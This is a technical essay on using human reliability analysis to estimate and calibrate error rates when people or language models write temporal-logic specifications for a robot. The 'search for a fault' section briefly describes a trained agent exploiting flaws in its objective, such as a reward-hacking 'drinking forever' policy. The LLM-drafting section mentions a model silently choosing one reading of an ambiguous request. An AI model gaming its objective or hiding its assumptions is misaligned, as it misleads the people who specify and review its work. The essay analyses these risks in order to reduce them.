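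In the final round, the teams only had to quantify one precisely defined error, a failure to notice that a valve had not closed. Their estimates varied less than before, but still considerably. Teams using THERP used different tables, or different rows of the same table. An analyst estimating errors in the robot's specification would face the same kind of choice with the tables for written procedures and for diagnosis. The teams that divided the work most finely also tended to overlook the most important errors, so treating each symbol of a formula as a separate task risks the same problem.

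*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up at an American plant's training simulator. The study assigned most methods to two teams of analysts each, and the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors. Of the four crews that took part, all failed the most difficult task, three failed the next most difficult, and none failed the two easier ones.

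Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, found that two teams using the same method usually produced estimates within a factor of about ten of each other. Most predictions ranked the tasks correctly, apart from the order of the two most difficult. The rankings were better than in the earlier Halden study, where many were wrong. Some analysts had taken part in both studies and may have learned from the first. They may also have found American crews easier to predict, and the plant visits probably helped.

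Many teams still underestimated the most difficult task. They agreed on which task was easiest but gave very different probabilities of failure for it. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts have no shared view of how often people fail when conditions are good.

Much of the disagreement came from analysts' decisions about how to apply a method. One estimate was an outlier because the team had misunderstood the definition of the failure it was supposed to estimate. These analysts were experienced and had a written definition, yet they made the same kind of error that they would be estimating for the person writing the robot's objective.

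These results only partly support the handbook's claim about relative merits. Analysts who know the work well can usually tell an easy task from a difficult one, but two teams' estimates for the same task may differ by a factor of ten. That difference is much larger than the effect of a second reader who halves the number of errors in a specification. The same team should therefore estimate errors with and without the reader, using the same method for both. Even then, the ratio between the estimates depends on what the method assumes about checking.

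### What simulator databases add

More recent projects collect results from many simulator sessions. The NRC's SACADA database records how operators perform in training, and HuREX, a Korean database, is similar. The NRC has worked out how to match SACADA's records to the categories of IDHEAS. Such databases should eventually provide the large samples that single experiments lack, but their data come from operators in control rooms.

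New reactors are more automated, so their operators may fail in ways that few existing records cover. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, examine what happens when an analyst needs data that the collection lacks. They built a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA, generated 21 artificial records with gaps like those in the NRC's data, and used Bayesian inference to estimate each quantity from these records.

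In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the human error probability (HEP) was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. The ratio could reach 5 to 10 where a condition had fewer than three records. For a lognormal distribution, this ratio is the square of the error factor, so a ratio of 10 corresponds to an error factor of about 3.2, and THERP's error factor of 5 for written procedures corresponds to a ratio of 25.

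Conditions with no records kept their prior distribution. In this model, the prior for a basic error probability is uniform from 0 to 1, so without data its 90% range runs from 5% to 95%. An analyst with no relevant records on specification writing would get a similar range. They could narrow it only by assuming that reactor data apply to specification writing, and the calculation cannot test that assumption.

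### How specification writing differs from the tested tasks

Five differences affect how far the test results carry over.

| Feature | Tested tasks | Writing a specification | Likely bias of an HRA estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | trained people, mostly following procedures | an author solving a new problem | too low |
| Time | often minutes | hours or days | too low if the method gives credit for spare time |
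| Feedback | instruments respond as people act | little or none until training | too low |
| Correct result | fixed before the test | open to dispute | either way |
| What turns the error into harm | events outside the crew's control | a learning algorithm that may gain from the error | too low for the harm |

#### New problems

The best evidence concerns the kind of work, specifically whether an estimate accounts for the thinking it requires. When analysts at Halden treated a crew's task as carrying out a procedure and ignored the thinking, they underestimated one failure rate by a factor of 25. THERP's estimate for a formula also leaves out thinking, and it is too low by a factor of 47 for the researchers in the LTL survey. The two factors are not directly comparable, since one comes from a difficult emergency and the other from questions chosen for their difficulty, but both estimates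 were too low, probably for the same reason.

Procedures also standardised the work less than analysts commonly assume. Crews at Halden with the same training and instructions handled the same accident in quite different ways. Specification writers often have no procedure, so their error rates probably vary more, which would make an average a poorer guide to any one writer.

#### Time

A method that lowers the HEP when people have plenty of time will probably underestimate authors' errors, because extra time does not help someone who sees no reason to act. In the harder loss-of-feedwater scenario, the crews were supposed to start emergency cooling when the water in the generators fell to a certain level, but two of the three level readings were wrong. The NRC judged that crews had enough time to act once they noticed the low level, and that the misleading readings were the main problem.

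More time alone does not help an author who wrongly thinks G(b → F c) sets a deadline for recharging, but it does help if the author uses it to try the formula on example traces or question the manager. Credit for time should therefore depend on how the author uses it, which SPAR-H's rating of available time does not consider.

#### Feedback

Operators often get a second chance because the plant keeps changing. Some crews at Halden did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but they all did before the reactor core was damaged. Most analysts had used THERP's dependence equations, in which the first failure makes the second more likely, and their estimates were too pessimistic. The NRC concluded that analysts should consider what new information reaches the crew after a failure, and rely less on whether the crew and the location are the same.

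Applied to a specification, this advice means giving less credit for recovery, because an author who writes F ¬s instead of G ¬s may get no new information until a trained robot enters the stairwell, if it ever does. A base HEP that already reflects operators' ability to notice and correct their own errors is too low for this author. The size of the bias is unknown, because none of these tests compared error rates with and without feedback on otherwise identical work.

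#### The correct result

Simulator studies need a definition of failure that an observer can apply. In the American study, failure usually meant that the crew "fails to perform X within t minutes". The definition was less clear in Zimolong's factory experiment. Participants had some incentive to keep a machine running to finish more parts, so Boring and colleagues question whether a late shutdown was an error or a deliberate gamble.

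The same doubt applies to the robot's early stop at the customer's address. Marking formulas against an expert's version can make the measured error rate too high, while starting from a finished English sentence makes it too low for the whole job of writing a specification. Nobody has measured both effects on the same specifications, so the net bias could be in either direction.

#### The search for a fault

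The last difference affects the harm an error may cause but not the human error probability (HEP). The conditions that make a wrongly set valve dangerous arise independently of the valve, whereas training may steer the robot towards the conditions in which an error in its objective matters.

Researchers who study rare errors sometimes do something similar on purpose. They combine conditions that strongly encourage an error, because they might otherwise never observe it. Boring and colleagues call this seeding and warn that the results may reveal little about normal operation. For a trained agent, the seeded test may be the more realistic one. In the experiment on reward functions, one would expect a competent algorithm to find the policy of drinking forever. Still, the evidence for this bias comes more from argument and single cases than from measured frequencies. Some errors also give the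 agent no advantage, so training will not steer it toward them.

### When a language model writes the draft

Increasingly, a person can describe the task in English, have a language model write the formula, and then review the formula. This changes which parts of the work HRA has to cover. The definition of an HEP readily applies to the model, and researchers can easily count its errors over thousands of sentences. But performance shaping factors such as stress and shift length don't apply to the model.

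When a model writes the draft, the person still has to decide what the robot should do, describe it and judge the draft. THERP's table for written procedures covers slips in writing items down, which is mostly the work the model takes over. The person's remaining work depends more on understanding, so it is even further from the tasks the methods were tested on than writing the specification without a model.

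Drafting by a model can still reduce errors a good deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gets 5% of clauses wrong and the reviewer misses half of those. Then 2.5% of clauses are wrong after review, compared with the 28% that the researchers in the LTL survey got wrong without review. The reviewer's assumed miss rate is not especially pessimistic, because participants in the capture-the-flag experiment who saw a specification that allowed a loss gave the wrong verdict more often than the right one.

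The reviewer's miss rate may also depend on the quality of the drafts. Someone who has approved 99 correct formulas in a row may read the hundredth less carefully. If a better model lowers the share of wrong clauses from 10% to 1%, but the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, the share still wrong after review only halves, from 1% to 0.5%. An analyst therefore shouldn't apply a miss rate from one model's drafts to another's.

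Better drafts also can't supply intentions that the request leaves out. If one request in ten omits something important, such as the manager's objection to early stops, about 10% of specifications will be wrong even when the model translates every sentence perfectly. The model could lower this figure by asking about early stops before it writes anything. If it instead picks a plausible reading without saying so, the omission could be harder to notice, because the reviewer gets a formula that looks complete and certain.

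Errors may also cluster in a new way when many people use the same model to write specifications. Suppose 100 building managers send the same sentence about recharging to 100 human writers, each with an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding it. On average, about one specification will be wrong, and there will almost never be ten or more wrong. If the managers all use one model with the same 1% chance of error, and it always gives the same answer, there is a 99% chance that every specification is right and a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong. The average error rate is the same, but an analyst responsible for the whole fleet faces a very different risk. Real models vary their answers somewhat, so the actual risk lies between these extremes.

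Dependence between the model and its reviewer also matters, but the worksheet questions about crew, location and time make little sense when one of the two is software. Researchers can instead show reviewers real drafts from the model and measure what share of its errors they accept.

### The case for using HRA anyway

Analysts have applied HRA to maintenance, medicine, air traffic control, space flight and new reactor designs. At first, it fit most of these fields imperfectly. Landing a plane has little in common with lining up valves, but both require attention, memory and correct action, and people's limits in these respects are the same in any industry. An analyst could argue that writing formulas requires the same abilities and is subject to the same limits.

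Aviation offers some support. Boring and colleagues describe a study by R. Maguire, who used HEART to estimate aircrew error rates in tasks such as landing and hovering. Maguire compared the estimates with a US Army safety database, after adjusting for errors that crews don't report, and found that the two agreed within a factor of ten. HEART was also among the methods whose estimates were closest for formulas.

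A team that refuses to estimate the probability of error still has to decide whether to pay for a second reader, and may act as if the author made no errors. The analysis can be useful even when its probability estimate is poor, for example if a task table prompts someone to ask about early deliveries. At Halden, the NRC gave more weight to whether analysts had found the causes of failure than to their numbers.

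This defence is convincing for the task analysis. For the probabilities, it holds only if the uncertainty range is wide enough. The researchers' error rate for formulas was far above the top of THERP's range, so anyone who relied on that range would have confidently underestimated the rate. Kirwan's analysts judged their own accuracy poorly, so there is little reason to expect that an expert would have noticed the problem. A rough number with a range from 1% to 60% might well be better than none, but an analyst can't get that range from the THERP handbook.

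The successful extensions also had advantages that specification writing lacks. Maguire had a record of errors to check against. Air traffic control has its own method, CARA. Gibson and Kirwan applied it to three real safety cases in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*. CARA has its own data and its own list of controllers' tasks, so its users do not have to decide which reactor task is most like guiding an aircraft. There is no comparable list of tasks for people who write formulas.

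In medicine, the 2024 study of drug labels used a modified form of HEART to estimate the reduction in medication errors from better labels. This estimate is comparative, and the correct drug can usually be checked against a prescription. A specification's author has no equivalent document to check against, because the author's task is to write it.

Some of the other extensions are still at an early stage. Al-Douri, Levine and Groth (2022), in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) for External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, point out that THERP and SPAR-H were not designed for work outside the control room, such as responding to a flood. They analysed one job, loading a portable pump onto a vehicle and unloading it, and identified 26 possible failures but did not yet estimate their probabilities. Nineteen of the failures were in carrying out an action, four in deciding and three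 in gathering information. In writing the robot's objective, most of the important failures would be in deciding.

Radziszewski and Sakurahara searched the literature from 2020 to 2025 on microreactors, which are very small nuclear reactors, and found eight works that quantified human error. Only one used a formal HRA method. It applied SPAR-H's basic error probabilities without analysing the tasks in detail, adjusting for conditions or assessing dependence. Microreactors will have trained operators, instruments and procedures, so operating one is much closer to the tasks on which HRA methods have been tested than writing a building manager's request for a delivery robot is.

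## Calibrating an estimate with new data and reporting it

A team that writes specifications regularly can gradually replace the values borrowed from reactors with values from its own records. Radziszewski and Sakurahara used a sensitivity analysis to find which inputs contributed most to the uncertainty of an HEP, so that new data could be collected for those first. For the robot's specification, the obvious inputs to start with are the author's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate.

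### Trial tasks with known answers

The team can get the most direct evidence by giving authors requests whose correct formal version it already knows. It might draw 20 requests at random from past projects, agree on a reference specification for each with the person who made the request, and give each request to a different author. Software can check whether the author's clauses are equivalent to the reference clauses, and the team can run both sets of definitions on recorded sensor data to see whether they label the same steps as true. The draw should be random because requests chosen for their difficulty, like the questions in the LTL surveys, would make the estimated error rate too high.

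Suppose 6 of the 20 specifications are faulty. That is 30%, but 20 is a small sample, and the team also has an HRA estimate. Groth, Smith and colleagues, in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, show how to combine the two. They express the HRA estimate as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β and a mean of α / (α + β). In effect, the distribution represents α errors in α + β earlier trials. They set α to 0.5 and choose β so that the mean equals the HRA estimate. THERP gave 4.7% for the robot's specification, or roughly 5%, so β is 9.5:

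0.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 0.05

To update this prior, the team adds the 6 faulty specifications to α and the 14 correct ones to β:

(0.5 + 6) / (0.5 + 6 + 9.5 + 14) = 6.5 / 30 ≈ 22%

The 90% range was 0.02% to 19% before the trials and is 11% to 35% after them. Twenty trials are therefore enough to show that the THERP estimate was much too low for these authors.

The choice of prior can still distort the result. Because α is always 0.5, a lower HRA estimate is treated as if it came from more earlier trials, which makes it harder to correct.

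| HRA estimate for an experienced author | Trials the prior is worth | Mean after 6 faulty specifications in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| HEART, 32% | 1.6 | 30% |
| IDHEAS-ECA, 6.7% | 7.5 | 24% |
| THERP, about 5% | 10 | 22% |
| SPAR-H, 2% | 25 | 14% |
| BAHAMAS, 0.6% | 83 | 6.3% |

The last prior carries as much weight as observations of 83 authors, although nobody has made those observations. If the true rate were 0.6%, six or more of 20 specifications would be faulty less than once in 500 million sets of trials. A team that sees such a conflict should drop the prior instead of averaging it with the data. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of prior is hard to shift with sparse data when the probability is low, and they recommend comparing it with more diffuse ones. A published error rate from similar work, such as the 28% for researchers' LTL formulas, would also be a better starting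 point than a reactor value.

What counts as an error affects the estimate as much as the prior does. Groth and colleagues updated SPAR-H with results from the American simulator study, in which four crews had to isolate a leaking steam generator and control its pressure. SPAR-H gave a failure probability of 17%. One crew failed outright, which raised the estimate to 21%. Two more succeeded but exceeded the experiment's 40-minute limit, and counting them as failures raised it to 50%. If the robot's manager is undecided about early stops at the address, the team should similarly publish one figure that counts them as errors and another that doesn't.

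The update treats the trials as independent. If five authors write four specifications each, an author who misunderstands F may get several wrong, so the 20 trials contain less information than 20 independent ones. If results from the same author have a correlation of 0.3, the 20 trials contain about as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 10.5 specifications by different people.

### How many error-free trials a low rate requires

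Suppose a team wants to support THERP's 0.003 at 95% confidence. It needs enough error-free trials that, if the true rate were 0.003 or higher, a run without errors would have at most a 5% chance:

(1 − 0.003)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.997 ≈ 998

The number of error-free trials required is approximately 3 divided by the error rate. A single error raises the requirement to nearly 1,600 trials. Twenty trials without an error rule out only error rates above 14%.

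Even a very good team would probably fail this test. Authors whose true error rate is 0.003 have only a 5% chance of completing 998 trials without an error. For a 90% chance, their true rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. So a team can't realistically demonstrate a rate of 0.003 for whole specifications, though it might for a short clause that authors write many times a day.

### Double authoring

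Reference answers take time to prepare, but a team can learn something without them if two people formalise the same requirement separately and use software to check whether the results are equivalent. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) describes an equivalence check on 30 requirements before and after a rewrite. The Spot library, which compares temporal logic formulas, found 24 pairs equivalent. In the other six, the new version implied the old one. A one-way implication is useful to know about because it means one formula is stricter. In the robot's case, perhaps only one person thought of ¬d U p, the ban on delivering before collecting.

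Let d be the share of requirements on which the two authors disagree. If each requirement has only one right meaning, two formulas that differ can't both be right, so every disagreement involves at least one error. The authors' error rates therefore satisfy:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

If they disagree on 12 of 50 requirements, d is 24% and their average error rate on this set is at least 12%. The team can calculate this minimum without knowing which of them was wrong.

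The bound leaves out some of the errors on requirements that both authors get wrong. The sum of their error rates is d, the share of requirements on which they disagree, plus the share on which both are wrong in different ways, plus twice the share on which both make the same error. Suppose each author gets 15 of 100 requirements wrong. On ten of these, both think "eventually" means "soon" and write the same formula, and their other five errors fall on different requirements. They then disagree on only ten requirements and agree on 90, including the ten for which they wrote the same wrong formula. The bound on their average error rate is therefore 5%, while the true rate is 15%.

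Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, used language models in place of people to measure how often disagreements between two formalisations involve an error and how often agreements are correct. Two isolated copies of a model formalised the requirements of four hardware designs. All 45 disagreements involved a real error. Of the 11 agreements, nine were right and two were wrong, because both copies had taken an ambiguous sentence too literally. Eleven agreements are too few for a reliable rate, but the two wrong ones show that comparing formalisations can miss a shared misreading.

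Agreement may be especially weak evidence when models do the writing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with accurate models. People share errors too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists types of error, such as reversing an "if … then", and takes some of them from a study of 604,000 wrong translations by logic students.

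One remedy is to look for the reading that nobody chose. In one of Shashank's tasks, a gift card had a $500 limit and a $5 bonus for large payments. The request didn't say whether the bonus counted toward the limit, but both formalisers and all three models that wrote the code assumed it did. Shashank then told another formaliser to adopt the opposite reading. This exposed the ambiguity and removed all three of the method's false approvals in ten programming tasks, but it also held back 12 of 87 correct approvals. For the robot, a third author could write the recharging clause as if the manager wants a deadline, and the team could then ask the manager which version is right.

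Disagreement is also ambiguous if the requirement has more than one defensible meaning, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law and used a solver to list the cases on which any two versions differed. The models split evenly on whether the AI Act prohibits police from using AI to categorise people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators are also divided, so it would be odd to count half the models as wrong. The team should record such a disagreement as a fault in the request.

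Vernie and Grabmair also had to match the concepts in one version to those in another before the solver could compare them. Two people writing the robot's specification can avoid this step by starting from the same five propositions, but the comparison then covers only the clauses they write.

A team with only one author can use software in place of a second. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes translating a formal rule back into English, formalising the English again, and checking whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as those that passed. The misconception about "eventually" would probably pass this check, because G(b → F c) translates to "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually recharges", which translates back to G(b → F c). In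 *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 requirements passed a similar check, but the 95% range for the pass rate still extends down to 94.3%.

### Planted errors and overlapping reviews

A team can measure a reviewer's miss rate by planting known errors in correct specifications, which is called seeding. Suppose a reviewer misses 7 of 20 planted errors. If the team starts from THERP's miss rate of 0.1, expressed as a prior with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the updated miss rate is (0.5 + 7) / (5 + 20), or 30%.

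The count is more informative if the team splits it by type of error. If the reviewer found nine of ten typing slips but four of ten clauses with a missing deadline, the miss rates are 10% and 60% before the team applies any prior. These rates already include the effect of misconceptions that reviewers share with authors, so the team no longer has to guess the level of dependence between the two.

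Each planted error must change the specification's meaning, which an equivalence check can confirm. The team must remove the errors before anyone trains a robot on the specification. Reviewers who know about the experiment may read more carefully than usual, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

Some specifications in the test should have no errors, so that the team can measure false alarms as well. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which examines automatic translation of mathematics into the proof language Lean, gives the share of a reviewer's rejections that are real errors. With e as the true error rate, m as the miss rate and f as the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects, it is:

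e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

The denominator is the total rejection rate, so a team that knows m and f can calculate e from the rejection rate in its ordinary reviews. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, reject 5% of correct clauses and reject 20% of clauses overall, the authors' error rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05), or about 23%, and about 81% of the rejections are real errors. The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

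#### Capture–recapture

Two reviewers who work separately provide another estimate without planted errors. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch and count how many turn up in a second catch. Researchers brought the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

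Suppose two reviewers check the same ten specifications, with 80 items in all. One finds six errors, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second reviewer found three of the first reviewer's six errors, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is:

6 × 5 / 3 = 10

Together the reviewers found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different errors, so about two of the estimated ten remain. That suggests an error rate of 12.5% per item before review and 2.5% after it. A correction for small samples gives 7 × 6 / 4 − 1 = 9.5 errors in total, so 1.5 remain.

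The method assumes that when one reviewer finds an error, the other is no more or less likely to find it. If some errors are obvious to both reviewers and others are hard for both to spot, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Suppose the specifications also contain seven recharging clauses that both reviewers misread as the author did. The reviewers still find six and five errors with three in common, so the estimate is ten, but the true total is 17. If the reviewers instead divide the work, for instance with one concentrating on definitions and the other on clauses, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

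In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated capture-recapture on documents with 30 defects. When both inspectors were skilled and all defects were easy to find, the typical estimate from the small-sample formula was right. When two thirds of the defects were hard to find, it was about 14, which is 53% too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* finds no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

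El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommend the small-sample formula for deciding whether to inspect a document again, since a wrong estimate of total defects can still lead to the right decision. If inspectors found 20 of 30 defects and the formula estimated a total of 24, a manager who requires them to find at least 57% would correctly accept the document. But a safety engineer who needs the number of remaining defects would get four instead of ten.

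### Structured expert judgment

When a team can't run trials, it can ask experts, but how it asks affects the answers. For the NRC, Comer, Seaver and colleagues tested two procedures by having 19 instructors estimate probabilities for 35 reactor tasks (*Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, 1984).

In direct estimation, each expert marks a probability on a scale from 1 in 1 down to 1 in 10 million, then marks an upper and a lower bound with 90% certainty. The experts don't discuss their answers, each sees the tasks in a different random order, and they write down any assumptions. The procedure requires at least six experts. It also requires precise task descriptions, because otherwise the experts will estimate different things. For example, "Writes the recharging clause wrongly" is too vague unless the description specifies how experienced the author is and whether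 the manager wants a deadline.

The alternative is to show experts two errors at a time and ask which is more likely. This takes at least ten experts, and their answers give only the errors' relative positions on a scale. To convert these positions to probabilities, the analyst needs at least two anchors, which are tasks with known error probabilities. In the first LTL survey, for example, 0.7% of the largest group's formulas had missing parentheses as their only fault and 16% lacked an "always". If experts place a reversed "if … then" halfway between these two errors, its estimated probability is √(0.007 × 0.16), or about 3.3%, assuming that equal steps on the scale multiply the probability by equal factors.

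Comer and colleagues found the experts' judgments consistent and preferred direct estimation for its ease and the quality of its results. But they had no observed error frequencies to compare with the estimates, so they could not show that either procedure predicts how often people fail. They also advised asking instructors rather than operators about rare events, because instructors have watched many people in the simulator. For specifications, the equivalent would be someone who has marked hundreds of formulas rather than someone who has only written them.

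A team can check its experts by including questions whose answers it knows from trial tasks or from published surveys such as those on LTL. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten known error rates, about nine should contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would get four or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tests, so a score of four is strong evidence of overconfidence. The team should also check how wide the ranges are, since a range like "between 0.01% and 99%" will almost always contain the true value but is too wide to be useful. It can then give more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and usually right.

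### What a report should state

The table shows the seven things a report should state, with entries for the 20 trial specifications.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Write definitions and clauses from a finished English request; authors have used temporal logic for two years |
| Unit | One specification, counted when the author hands it over |
| Standard of correctness | Same meaning as a reference that the requester approved after seeing example traces |
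| Source of each value | THERP's 4.7%, rounded to 5%, as the prior; 6 faulty specifications in 20 trials |
| Dependence | One specification per author, treated as independent; no credit for review |
| Uncertainty | Mean of 22%, 90% range from 11% to 35% |
| Distance from tested tasks | Requests came from the same company's past projects; the trials left out settling the intent |

The last item prevents the most tempting misuse of the result, which is to multiply the number of robots in a fleet by 22%. That figure applies to the manager's first thoughts, so it shouldn't be used for finished requests.

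### Which decisions each kind of evidence supports

Finding weak steps requires the least evidence. A task table, borrowed values and a few experts' opinions are enough to suggest that the recharging clause is worth rechecking, and checking a clause that turns out to be right takes little effort. Double authoring is particularly useful for finding weak steps because each disagreement identifies a specific clause and gives the manager an example to decide on.

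A team that wants to rank notations, tools or review schemes needs to test them on comparable tasks. Planted errors work well for comparing review schemes because each scheme can be tested on the same errors. The samples have to be larger than many teams would expect. If one tool leaves 6 faulty specifications in 20 and another leaves 3, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The team needs about 120 specifications per tool for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between fault rates of 30% and 15%. Borrowed values are weak evidence for such a ranking, since the HRA methods give such different estimates of the benefit of a second reader.

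An absolute figure in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, needs the strongest evidence. It should come from trials that cover the whole process, including review, on requests like those the system will face. Measuring the errors that remain after review is safer than multiplying an author's error rate by a reviewer's miss rate, because the errors authors make most often may be the ones reviewers miss. The safety case should use the top of the uncertainty range instead of the mean. For the 20 unreviewed specifications, that is 35%. A team that needs an upper limit of 1% would have to complete about 300 reviewed trials without finding any remaining errors, and table values or expert opinion can't replace those trials.
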